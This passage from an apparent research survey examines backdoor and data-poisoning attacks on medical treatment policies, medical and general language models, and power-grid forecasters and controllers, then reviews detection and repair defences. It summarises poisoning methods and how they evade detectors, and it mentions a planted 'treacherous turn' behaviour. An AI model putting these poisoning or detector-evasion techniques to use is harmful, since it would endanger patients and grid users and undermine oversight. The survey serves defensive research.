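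The ranking of methods reverses on MountainCar, so no method is safe everywhere. Weighted importance sampling also has a weakness unrelated to attacks. If the new policy always picks a single treatment in a given situation, a patient whose doctor departed from it even once gets a weight of zero. With 20 decisions per patient and 90 percent agreement on each, only about 12 percent of patients would count towards the estimate.

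A sensible precaution would be to compare the results of two different kinds of method. In the HIV test with 5 percent of states altered, the attack on Bellman residual minimisation caused an error of 334 percent, while the attack on weighted importance sampling caused one of less than 0.01 percent. However, each attack was aimed at only one method, and an attacker who expected the comparison might find changes that mislead both. VentPilot's developers did use a second method, fitted Q-evaluation, which Lobo and colleagues did not test.

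The HIV result is also less alarming than it sounds because, according to the listed settings, the attack pushed the estimate down. That could get a good policy rejected, but getting a harmful policy approved requires pushing the estimate up. The cancer attack did push the estimate up, and its largest error was about 11 percent.

Real records could be easier to attack, however, because real doctors may disagree with a new policy in at least 25 percent of decisions. The simulated doctors acted at random in only 5 or 10 percent of decisions and otherwise followed the policy under evaluation. When Lobo and colleagues raised the random share in the HIV simulator from 5 to 25 percent, the error for the doubly robust method rose from 118 to 1,489 percent.

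Standard checks for unusual records did not reliably distinguish altered states from untouched ones. In the cancer data, one detector flagged every altered state but also 26 percent of the untouched ones. With 5 percent of states altered, five out of six of its alarms would be false. A second detector found only 2 percent of the altered states.

### Would a backdoor work in a treatment policy?

This attack changes how good a policy looks without changing what it does. The closest evidence on backdoors comes from attacks on stored datasets, such as *BAFFLE* and *CS-GBA*, which worked on simulated robots and, for *BAFFLE*, a driving task. Treatment policies also learn from stored data, and some use the same algorithms. The steroid policy that Zhang and colleagues trained for sepsis uses CQL, the cautious algorithm that *CS-GBA* overcame in a simulated walking robot.

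Medical policies differ from those robots in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. The steroid policy makes one decision every 24 hours, so a five-day stay involves only five decisions. In the robot experiments, a trigger that appeared once in 20 steps did little damage. In a hospital, a trigger might appear for only one decision, but that decision would cover a whole day of treatment. The herbal prescription policy can choose only treatment intensities that doctors had used, so a backdoor could make it choose the wrong treatment for a patient but not an unheard-of dose.

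Developers' tests could also miss a backdoor in these policies. If the training and test records come from the same poisoned archive, the test set contains poisoned records too. In a *BAFFLE*-style attack, those records show a harmful action followed by a high reward, so a backdoored policy that takes the harmful action might score better than a clean one. Testing the policy on records from a different source would avoid this. Zhang and colleagues did this, training on MIMIC-IV and testing on eICU.

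### Medical language models

Language models learn partly from public web pages, which outsiders can alter far more easily than hospital records. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team did the research, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoned models.

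This attack poisoned particular medical topics rather than planting a backdoor with a secret trigger. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study claiming that surgeons can safely open the skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could hide such text in a web page's code, where a program collecting training data would read it but human visitors would not see it. The team also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, the checker caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content.

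Tampering with a model after pretraining can have similar effects. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* reports that harmful recommendations became more common as the share of poisoned fine-tuning examples rose, while scores on medical benchmarks held steady. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, from 2024, describes inserting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights, without altering its training data.

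In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models need more poisoned data for an attack to work. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones much more text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

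The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

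By this measure, the medical experiment's 0.001 percent is not especially small. In a training set of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), that share would be a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used.

None of these 72 models was medical, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also did not settle whether more complex behaviours, such as backdoors in agents, need more poisoned data.

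### Hospital insiders

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) draw on 41 earlier studies to construct eight scenarios showing who could poison medical AI from inside a health system. In one, an employee with access to a hospital's image archive adds 250 to 300 altered scans, and a pneumonia detector learns to miss cases in certain groups of patients. In another, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. An AI note-taker enters their false histories into the health records, and other systems later learn from them.

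The scenarios show how many people can add training data as part of their ordinary work, including radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators. None of them would have to break into a training machine, and the fake patients would not even need a job at the hospital. Abtahi and colleagues also point out that hospitals often avoid comparing identifiable records across patients because of privacy law, although such comparisons could reveal a coordinated attack.

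The paper states that its scenarios are not documented incidents. Its estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed come from expert judgement. The abstract says that delays commonly range from 6 to 12 months, but a later passage gives 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems that pass normal validation.

The proposed defence, MEDLEY, which Abtahi and Seoane helped to develop, is also untested. It runs several different models side by side, and staff investigate when the models disagree systematically. For example, a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients might point to poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues label every version as unvalidated and say they have not assessed how much computing it needs or whether it would be practical in a clinic. Nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise.

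Two of the scenarios come close to a treatment agent. In one, an agent that schedules operating rooms learns from fake feedback to favour certain providers. In the other, a language model learns from tampered staff feedback to recommend particular medicines. Neither system chooses a series of doses as a patient's condition changes.

### Are 100 to 500 samples enough?

Abtahi and colleagues conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI systems regardless of dataset size, but the evidence does not support this conclusion for treatment agents.

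They summarize earlier experiments as showing that 150 to 300 samples gave success rates of 65 to 80 percent against reinforcement-learning agents for workflow and scheduling. They cite only the *SleeperNets* paper for this, but in that paper Rathbun and colleagues reported their poisoning as a share of time steps rather than as a number of samples, and none of their tasks involved scheduling or medicine.

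The evidence from language models is stronger, but it doesn't fit the range either, because 100 documents were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The summary's entry for language models of the same sizes cites a different paper and gives training sets of 1 million to 100 million tokens, while Souly and colleagues used 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

A "sample" also means different things in different studies. Each document in the gibberish experiment contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, and the model learned to predict every one of them, so the 250 documents supplied 100,000 to 225,000 poisoned predictions. A poisoned step in a patient's record teaches an agent about only one decision. Counted this way, the 20,000 states that *TrojDRL* poisoned were fewer than the poisoned predictions in the 250 documents. The attack on industrial robot arms needed only five demonstrations,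 but each recorded many steps.

A nearly constant number of altered hospital stays might still be enough to backdoor a treatment agent, even as the archive grows. If clean records never contain the trigger, adding more of them does not directly contradict the backdoor. However, cautious algorithms such as CQL favor actions that are common in the data, and a harmful action that appears a fixed number of times is rarer in a larger archive. Settling the question would require planting the same number of altered stays in archives of different sizes and training a policy on each.

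## What has been shown for power grids?

Researchers have planted backdoors in software that identifies failed power lines and in software that forecasts solar and wind output, neither of which controls equipment. Learned agents that do control equipment have also failed under attack in simulations, but most of these attacks left training untouched and deceived the agents afterward. One study of a microgrid controller lists backdoors among its attacks, but they target an agent that has already been trained.

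### Jobs for a learned agent

A power network consists of lines and buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The voltage at each bus usually has to stay between 95 and 105 percent of its intended level. An agent can help by adjusting generators, transformers and capacitors. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents to do this in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. Several of the team work for ISO New England, a regional grid operator. In their example of a reward, the agent gains points if every voltage is in range and loses points if any is outside it. The penalty is much larger if a voltage falls below 80 percent or rises above 120 percent. An attacker who could edit those rewards could try the same methods that work on game-playing agents.

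Another job is rerouting power when a line is close to overloading. An agent can change how lines connect at a substation, or have some generators produce more and others less. *RL2Grid*, the set of month-long training tasks built on the French operator's simulator, covers this job for a single agent. Real grids have many control points, so *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides the job among several agents.

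Agents can also run batteries and microgrids. A microgrid is a small network, such as one on an island or a military base, that can operate without the main grid. Because it has few generators, its voltage and frequency can change quickly, and an agent has to keep both steady.

Day-ahead scheduling usually uses a learned model only to forecast the next day's demand, sunshine and wind. A conventional optimisation program then uses the forecast to choose the cheapest schedule for batteries, other equipment and power purchases.

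### What do utilities use in 2026?

Utilities already rely on learned forecasts. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, uses a Google weather model to decide each day how to meet predicted demand, according to Google Cloud (2026). Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports savings of up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting and of $20 million from using AI to improve dispatch, the choice of which power stations run and when.

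Grid operators are much more cautious about letting AI control equipment. PJM coordinates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States. In October, its chief strategy officer, Khan, wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026) that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". PJM uses AI to review applications from new power plants, and sees uses for it in forecasting, planning outages and training operators.

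The California grid operator runs several AI agents in daily operation. They check more than 500 requests a night to take power stations and lines out of service, in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decision. These details come from the company that built the system, in Khuhro's article *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. A poisoned agent of this kind could mislead a reviewer but could not open a switch. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US energy department is also funding AI tools that would support operators in real time.

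The closest thing to learned control of a large grid is a 2020 prototype, a voltage-control agent described in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*. Its developers installed it in the control centre of State Grid's company in Jiangsu, China, where it exchanged data with the centre's management system every five minutes and could choose an action in less than 20 milliseconds. They tested it on snapshots of the actual grid rather than by letting it change settings unsupervised. They retrained it periodically after installation, and each retraining would give an attacker another chance to poison it.

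Four years later, Shi and colleagues still called the use of such agents in working power systems "nascent". Rerouting remained a research benchmark in 2026.

Poor records could make a poisoned system hard to investigate. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did. An investigator looking for a trigger would need that information.

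### Poisoning a forecast

A poisoned agent sends a wrong command to the grid. A poisoned forecaster produces a wrong number, and an optimiser that nobody has tampered with turns it into a schedule. The optimiser picks the cheapest schedule that respects the network's limits if the forecast is right. Write ŷ for the forecast, y for what really happens, a(ŷ) for the schedule and C for its cost. The damage is then

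damage = C(a(ŷ), y) − C(a(y), y)

The second term is the cost of the schedule that the optimiser would have chosen with a perfect forecast.

This arrangement gives the attacker less control, because the optimiser will not choose a schedule that breaks a voltage limit under the forecast, however strange the forecast is. The schedule can still break the limit the next day, when the real weather differs from the forecast. But the attacker does not need access to the control system, and utilities already use learned forecasts.

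A larger forecast error does not always do more damage. Suppose a utility starts a backup generator whenever it expects demand above 100 megawatts, and actual demand is 95. A forecast of 70 is wrong by 25 megawatts but changes nothing, because the generator would also stay off with a correct forecast. A forecast of 101 is wrong by only 6, yet the utility pays to start a generator it doesn't need.

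The review by Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, describes a 2019 experiment in which an attack without a trigger altered the past demand and temperature records used for forecasting. The resulting forecasts were vulnerable even with attack detectors in place.

### GridTroj

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) added a trigger and traced the false forecast's effect on the network. Their attack, GridTroj, targets forecasts for small solar and wind installations. The forecasting model reads one to seven days of past data and predicts the next day in 15-minute steps. If the past data contains the trigger, the model outputs the forecast the attacker wants.

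They tested the attack on three operating tasks:

- Voltage control, where the optimiser minimises the power lost in the lines plus a penalty for voltages that are out of range.
- Economic dispatch, where it minimises the daily cost of buying power, running batteries, discarding surplus solar power and switching lines.
- A combined task, which includes the equipment from both and adds the charging of electric cars.

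Each task ran on four standard test feeders with 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses. A feeder is the part of a network that carries power from a substation to customers. The table averages results over the four feeders, with 200 scenarios for each task on each feeder. "Extra cost" is the damage as a percentage of the cost under a perfect forecast.

| Task | Extra cost, clean forecaster | Extra cost, GridTroj | Voltage violations, clean forecaster | Voltage violations, GridTroj |
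|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11% | 87% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Combined | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The "cost" behind the 87 percent figure includes penalties whose size the researchers chose, so the figure can't be read as money. The result for economic dispatch is easier to interpret, because there the attack raised the daily operating cost by about 17 percent compared with a clean forecaster. Voltages went out of range several times as often, but still less than 1 percent of the time on average, so the attack mainly made the network more expensive to run rather than unstable.

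In one example on the 33-bus feeder, the backdoored model predicted too much solar power, so the batteries did not charge enough in advance. In the evening, the utility had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt car charging. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the utility could not interrupt charging, the optimiser found no way to run the network within its limits. The transformer and capacitor settings did not change.

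GridTroj is further evidence that forecast error is a poor measure of damage. Chen and colleagues compared it with BackTime, a general-purpose backdoor for forecasting models, by dividing the damage from each attack by how much the attack changed the forecast. By this measure, GridTroj did about twice as much damage as BackTime in voltage control, 1.7 times as much in the combined task and 1.3 times as much in economic dispatch. A utility that monitors only its average forecast error could therefore overlook the more harmful attack.

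Without the trigger, the backdoored model's average error was 4 to 6 percent higher than a clean model's on the three larger feeders and 16 percent higher on the smallest. Two programs that look for unusual data did no better than guessing at picking out the poisoned data.

### How much access does GridTroj need?

Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who can see the inputs and outputs of the forecaster and the optimiser but doesn't know the forecaster's design or weights. But their procedure involves training the forecaster, which would be easy for a company that sells forecasts and not for someone who only contributes data. They expect outside vendors to run many of these forecasters, so a malicious or compromised vendor is a plausible attacker.

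The attacker must also alter the input data once the forecaster is in use. Anyone who can do that could try to mislead a forecaster without a backdoor too. Agah and colleagues describe an experiment in which false temperatures, wrong by as little as one degree, caused large errors in a clean model's demand forecasts. Chen and colleagues give no figures for a clean forecaster that receives the trigger, so it is unclear how much of the damage depends on the backdoor.

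They also conclude that backdoors generally do more harm than test-time attacks on forecasting models trained without tampering. Their comparison does not establish this, because it used an older type of model for the test-time attack, which may explain the difference.

### The fault-location backdoor

When a line fails, operators need to know which one so they can isolate and repair it. In *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, Bai, Wang and Li (2022) planted a backdoor in models that identify the failed line. They used 1,642 simulated cases from a standard 68-bus test system, covering four types of short circuit. The models had to classify each case as one of 86 fault locations or "no fault".

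The trigger changed one of the model's input values. Poisoning 10 percent of the training cases, or about 130 cases, made all three types of model output the attacker's chosen location more than 98.4 percent of the time when the trigger was present. Accuracy on normal cases fell by 0.04 percent for a simple neural network, 1.8 percent for a convolutional network and 9.3 percent for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier.

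This model is a classifier, not an agent. It identifies a line, and people or other equipment decide what to do. Bai and colleagues warn that wrong answers could lead to cascading failures or blackouts, but they did not simulate either. They set out physical rules, such as Ohm's law, that the false measurements must obey to pass a control centre's checks. However, they report only success rates and accuracy, not whether the altered data passed such checks.

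Chen and colleagues say that their paper, GridTroj, identifies the backdoor threat in power system operation "for the first time". That claim is too broad, because locating faults is part of operating a grid, and Bai and colleagues had described a backdoor attack on fault location four years earlier. Bai and colleagues said they knew of no earlier backdoor attack in power systems, and GridTroj does not cite them. GridTroj does seem to be the first study to trace a backdoor from a forecast, through an optimiser, to the resulting cost and voltages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar poisoning attack from 2022 that aimed to raise operating costs, but it worked only on linear regression, a much simpler type of forecasting model.

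### Attacks on learned controllers

In November 2025, researchers at the US national laboratory for renewable energy presented *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control*. Their agent keeps the voltage and frequency of a simulated microgrid stable. They attacked it with false sensor readings, altered commands, false rewards and "strategically triggered backdoors".

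Subtle attacks that depended on the microgrid's state or altered rewards made control significantly worse, and conventional monitoring did not detect them. Large changes to the sensor readings prevented the agent from observing the microgrid's condition, but operators would notice these changes more easily. Attacks on several channels at once had severe effects and briefly destabilised voltage and frequency.

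Most of this evidence concerns test-time attacks. The study describes its attacks as targeting the inputs and outputs of the trained agent, which is too late to plant a backdoor in the usual sense. Retraining the agent would not remove a manipulation that starts only in a particular state, though it may look like a backdoor from outside. The false rewards would count as a training-time attack if the agent kept learning after deployment.

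In *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, Taher and Sarwat (2026) studied several agents that share control of voltage in a simulated microgrid with 14 buses and six power sources. The agents worked well in normal conditions but became unstable when an attacker falsified their measurements or changed the equipment's target voltages. Both are test-time attacks. Changing the target voltages would also disrupt a conventional controller, so that result is weak evidence of risks specific to learning.

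In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) changed the demand and renewable-power readings given to a learned voltage controller by at most 5 percent. The power network then went outside its safe range by more than three times as much as it did under a conventional controller. They did not alter the agent's training, so this was also a test-time attack.

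The clearest example of poisoned training in an energy agent is a 2022 experiment by Gunn and colleagues, which Agah and colleagues describe. The agent set electricity prices to maximise profit, and the attackers altered its recorded experience so that it learned in the wrong direction. Attacks of this kind can stop the agent from improving, make it lose money or increase peak demand. The attack used no trigger, and the agent did not operate any grid equipment.

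| Experiment | Learned system | Type of attack | Test network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Fault-location classifier | Training time, with a trigger | 68 buses, simulated short circuits |
| GridTroj | Forecaster for an optimiser | Training time, with a trigger | Feeders with 13 to 123 buses, 15-minute steps |
| Gunn and colleagues | Pricing agent | Training time, no trigger | None |
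| Renewable-energy laboratory | Voltage and frequency agent | Test time, apart from false rewards | Simulated microgrid |
| Taher and Sarwat | Several voltage-control agents | Test time | Microgrid with 14 buses and six sources |
| Chen, Arnold and colleagues | Voltage-control agent | Test time | Simulated benchmark |

None of these experiments clearly shows a control agent that learned a backdoor during training. Agah and colleagues found much less research on poisoned training than on test-time attacks, and attribute this to an assumption that training is secure. Work on defences also emphasises test-time attacks. For example, *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) prepares a voltage controller for them. The assumption of secure training looks weak for power grids, where developers have to update their models often as more renewable power comes online and extreme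 weather becomes more common.

### From a test feeder to a national grid

A national grid differs from these test networks in design as well as size. Most feeders branch out like a tree, so power has only one route to each customer. High-voltage transmission networks have many loops, and most operators plan them to survive the loss of any single line or generator. An error that overloads a line on a feeder may therefore do little harm on a transmission network.

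One poisoned forecaster would also matter less in a grid that relied on many. If a grid used 100 equally important solar forecasts and one was 30 percent too high, the total would be off by only 0.3 percent. But if a single vendor supplied all 100, one backdoor could raise the whole forecast by 30 percent. GridTroj's experiments assume that different vendors run the forecasters and do not share data.

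GridTroj's results were generally weaker on larger feeders. In voltage control, the extra cost fell from 123 percent on the 33-bus feeder to 78 percent with 69 buses and 45 percent with 123 buses, although it was only 103 percent on the smallest feeder, which has 13 buses. Size may not explain the whole drop, because the share of buses with solar or wind power also fell, from about 12 percent on the 33-bus feeder to 7 percent on the largest.

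Small tests can also make an attack look less dangerous than it is. GridTroj's model calculates a steady state for each 15-minute step, so it leaves out the seconds after a disturbance. On a large grid, one failure can overload other lines and spread over a wide area. A simulation of a single feeder cannot show this spread or how protective equipment and operators might stop it.

Learned voltage control itself seems to work on larger networks. Shi and colleagues tested an agent on ISO New England's model of its grid, which they simplified from about 21,000 buses to about 1,200 by merging buses separated only by circuit breakers. The agent corrected every voltage problem in a single step, even after ten combinations of equipment failures that were not in its training.

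Shi and colleagues also trained agents on simulations of smaller networks in which the lines' electrical properties were wrong by up to 20 percent, then tested them on accurate models. The agents controlled voltage nearly as well as before. This suggests that careless or random tampering with a grid simulator would not do much harm to such an agent. However, they did not test errors chosen deliberately, as an attacker's would be.

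## Can a poisoned agent be detected or repaired?

A poisoned agent can sometimes be detected or partly repaired. In tests on small simulated agents, good detectors distinguished poisoned agents from clean ones most of the time, usually after training on labelled examples of both. Several defences also restore much of an agent's performance while a trigger is present. But nobody has a reliable way to remove a backdoor completely, and most defences need clean data or a trustworthy simulator, which the victim of a poisoning attack may not have.

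| Defence | How it works | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Compares statistics of the agent's parameters with those of known agents | The weights, and examples of clean and poisoned agents |
| Trigger inversion | Searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour | Usually the weights, some clean data and a lot of computing |
| Activation monitoring | Raises an alarm when the network's internal signals are unusual | The weights and many clean runs |
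| Observation cleaning | Filters out parts of the input that do not vary in normal use | Clean runs, but not the weights |
| Retraining | Overwrites the backdoor | The weights, and usually clean data or a clean simulator |
| Planning | Simulates possible triggers, then simulates safer actions | A simulator and a way to measure harm, but not the weights |

### Looking for traces in the weights

Planting a backdoor changes a network's weights, which can leave statistical traces. TrojAI, a US intelligence programme that began in 2020, paid research teams to find such traces (final report by Reese and colleagues). One team summarised each layer using simple statistics, such as the largest, average and spread of its weights, along with its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. An ordinary classifier then learned from labelled examples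 which combinations of these numbers indicated a backdoor.

This method is fast because it never runs the agent. In TrojAI's first round on reinforcement learning, it checked all the agents in about ten minutes. But it works less well on larger networks, where an attacker can spread small changes across more spare parameters.

The need for examples is a bigger problem in practice, because a hospital that downloads one dosing policy has no collection of clean and poisoned versions to compare it with. A hospital that could train its own versions would hardly need the download. Detection is much easier if the supplier adapted a public model and the defender has the original, because the defender can examine what changed.

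### Working backwards to the trigger

In trigger inversion, the defender looks for a small change to the input that reliably switches the model's behaviour. If a small patch makes a warehouse robot speed up no matter what else is in view, the robot probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew larger.

Searching for a trigger takes a lot of computation and usually assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same. The search can fail if the attacker planted several triggers for the same behaviour, or one that resembles ordinary data. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to agents. It reconstructs the trigger by optimisation and then removes the backdoor from the trained policy. This requires a clean environment but no knowledge of the attack.

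### TrojAI's poisoned agents

TrojAI's evaluators built four environments for testing detectors on agents. In LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid to a green goal square and must find the one gap in a line of lava. It sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. Reaching the goal after t of the T allowed steps earns 1 − 0.9t/T, so faster routes earn more. The trigger rescales every number in the observation, and while it is present the agent earns its reward for walking into lava instead of reaching the goal.

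Rearranging the lava could not produce that trigger, so the next environment, Randomized LavaWorld, scattered the lava at random. Its trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which could occur by chance but rarely did. In Colorful Memory, the agent had to remember an object from one room and find its match at the end of a corridor. A certain pattern of wall colours made the agent go to the wrong object.

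The fourth environment, based on the Safety Gymnasium simulator, was the closest to robotics. A wheeled vehicle used a simulated laser scanner to reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects wandered around. When those objects moved in formation, for example by flanking the vehicle, it drove at the obstacle instead.

The table shows the results that Reese and colleagues analysed in detail. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned agent higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

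| Environment | Agents | Detectors analysed | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, 2023 | 296 | 19, from five teams | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory, 2024 | 48 | 17, from five teams | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium, 2024 | 80 | 8, from four teams | 0.950 |

In the original LavaWorld, the weight-analysis team scored 0.99 and a team from the research institute SRI scored 1.00, though the averages in the table include only detectors that had already met a performance threshold. These scores also measure how well a detector ranks agents, whereas an owner needs a yes-or-no verdict. The report's breakdown of results implies that about 87 percent of verdicts were correct in Colorful Memory and about 90 percent in Safety Gymnasium.

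Some agents were much harder to judge than others. Only 5 of the 17 detectors were right about one Colorful Memory agent. In Safety Gymnasium, detectors were right 84 percent of the time about the agents with the highest success rates in one test setting, and 94 percent of the time about the rest. A careful attacker could train several backdoored agents, run publicly available detectors on them and release one that passes.

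It is also unclear how well a detector for one kind of agent would work on another. Reese and colleagues conclude that methods often fail when moved between types of AI, and that the teams had to do significant work to adapt them. Their direct test used three rounds of image classifiers. Some detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one team's submissions generalised better over the course of the programme.

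The results of the agent rounds are not enough to answer the question, because the teams could tune their detectors to each environment. NIST, which ran the leaderboard, warns that a detector's score applies only to the dataset tested.

### Honest training can leave triggers too

A model can acquire something like a backdoor without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" and give the example of a classifier that learns to associate cows with grass. A warehouse robot might similarly learn to speed up over yellow floor markings because all the clear aisles in its training had them. An attacker with no access to its training could then make it speed up by putting yellow tape on the floor.

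This makes detection results harder to interpret. Finding the yellow markings reveals a real danger, but it isn't evidence of sabotage. That distinction may not matter much to an owner who only wants a safe robot, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to sue the supplier. The same tools can also help to find and fix accidental flaws.

The TrojAI evaluators also tested whether a more elaborate hidden behaviour would arise without poisoning. This was the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI behaving well until its overseers can no longer stop it. The evaluators built simple environments whose rewards favoured such a turn. No agent developed one through ordinary training, but the evaluators could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the data.

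### Monitoring the network's activations

A defender who can't tell whether an agent is poisoned can monitor it while it runs. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) recorded how strongly individual neurons respond. Their backdoored agent navigated a lava grid like TrojAI's, and its trigger was also a cross of lava squares.

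One monitor recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 runs without the trigger and treated the range between each neuron's 2nd and 98th percentiles as normal. It flagged a later run if too many readings fell outside these ranges. It caught 92 percent of runs with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3 percent of those without it.

If attacks are rare, say one run in 10,000, a 3 percent false-alarm rate would give the owner about 300 false alarms for each real one. The monitor also judged whole runs, so the results don't show whether it would have raised the alarm before the agent stepped into the lava. Vyas and colleagues picked the best of 720 combinations of settings after testing them on triggered runs, and a real defender would have no such runs.

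### A provable way to clean observations

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that filters what the agent observes and leaves the agent itself unchanged. The defender first runs the agent in an environment free of triggers, collects its observations, and uses a standard calculation to find the directions in which they vary noticeably. These directions form the "safe subspace". The filter deletes everything outside this subspace from each new observation before the agent receives it.

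In the video game Boxing, for example, the agent read 32 numbers from the game's memory, one of which was always zero in normal play. The attacker used that number as the trigger, but the filter deleted it because it never varied in the clean data.

The proof relies on this kind of separation. Write P for the filter, s for an ordinary observation and f for what the trigger adds to it. If f lies entirely in the deleted directions, then

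P(s + f) = P(s) + P(f) = P(s)

and the agent receives the same input with or without the trigger. The only remaining losses come from deleting some useful information and from estimating the safe subspace with limited data. The theorem states that, with high probability,

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(Σ λᵢ) + ε

V* is the best possible return without an attack, and V is the return of the filtered agent under attack. L limits how sharply the agent's choices can change when its observation changes. Each λᵢ is the variance of clean observations along one deleted direction, and ε is the estimation error. The number of clean samples the theorem requires is roughly proportional to D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), where D is the number of values in an observation.

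These limits are very loose. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, but L/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 × L. The guarantee is therefore informative only if L × √(Σ λᵢ) is below 0.01. In the game Breakout, where an observation has 28,224 values, the expression for the number of samples comes to about 28 billion for an ε of 10, before including the theorem's other factors.

The filter did far better than that in practice. The agents regained their normal performance with the trigger present, using at most a few dozen clean samples in Boxing and tens of thousands in Breakout. The defender had to choose carefully how many directions to keep, because keeping too few removed useful information and keeping too many let the trigger through. Bharti and colleagues chose the number by looking for a sudden drop in the variances, which came after 24 directions in Boxing and near 20,000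 in Breakout.

The filter's weak point is its assumption about where triggers lie. Vyas and colleagues trained a Breakout agent whose trigger was a missing tile in the wall. The game's rules make that gap practically impossible, but it has the same shapes and colours as the rest of the screen, so the filter kept it and the agent's performance did not recover. The procedure also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

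*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) later applied the same mathematics to controllers for mobile-phone networks. It reports full recovery using only eight clean episodes in one set of tests. Its guarantee also assumes that triggers lie outside the safe subspace.

### Planning ahead with *Plan2Cleanse*

Bharti and colleagues designed their filter for triggers that an attacker adds to the agent's observations, not for triggers that consist of a series of events, such as an opponent's moves in a contest. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) deals with the second kind by training another agent to provoke the first into failing, then retraining the first to resist. *Plan2Cleanse* replaces both rounds of training with a search. The defender doesn't need the agent's weights but must have a simulator to run the agent in.

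The search looks for the opponent's actions that make the agent do as badly as possible. If rₜ is the agent's reward at step t, it maximises the expected value of

−(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a possible sequence of moves. The program simulates a branch, records how badly the agent did, and searches more heavily in the branches where the agent did worst.

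A robot's possible movements form a continuous range, so the program can't list them all. At each point, it picks either a random movement or one that lies closer to the most damaging movement found so far than to any other it has tried. As the search goes on, it samples the dangerous regions more finely. The program then replays the worst sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure.

The second stage runs after deployment. When the opponent's move falls in a known dangerous region, the program makes several alternatives to the agent's planned action by adding small random changes to it, then simulates them. It carries out whichever action gives the highest return over the next few steps. Otherwise, the agent acts as usual.

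#### Detection

In two of the test environments, a simulated humanoid or four-legged "ant" raced an opponent to a goal. In the third, a malicious phone on a mobile network sent signals that made the controller disconnect other phones. The researchers built ten backdoored agents for each environment and divided the network controllers into three groups by how readily they responded to the trigger.

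The table shows how often each method found at least one working trigger within 1,000 simulated episodes, over 500 attempts.

| Task | Random search | *PolicyCleanse* | *Plan2Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Network, responds readily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
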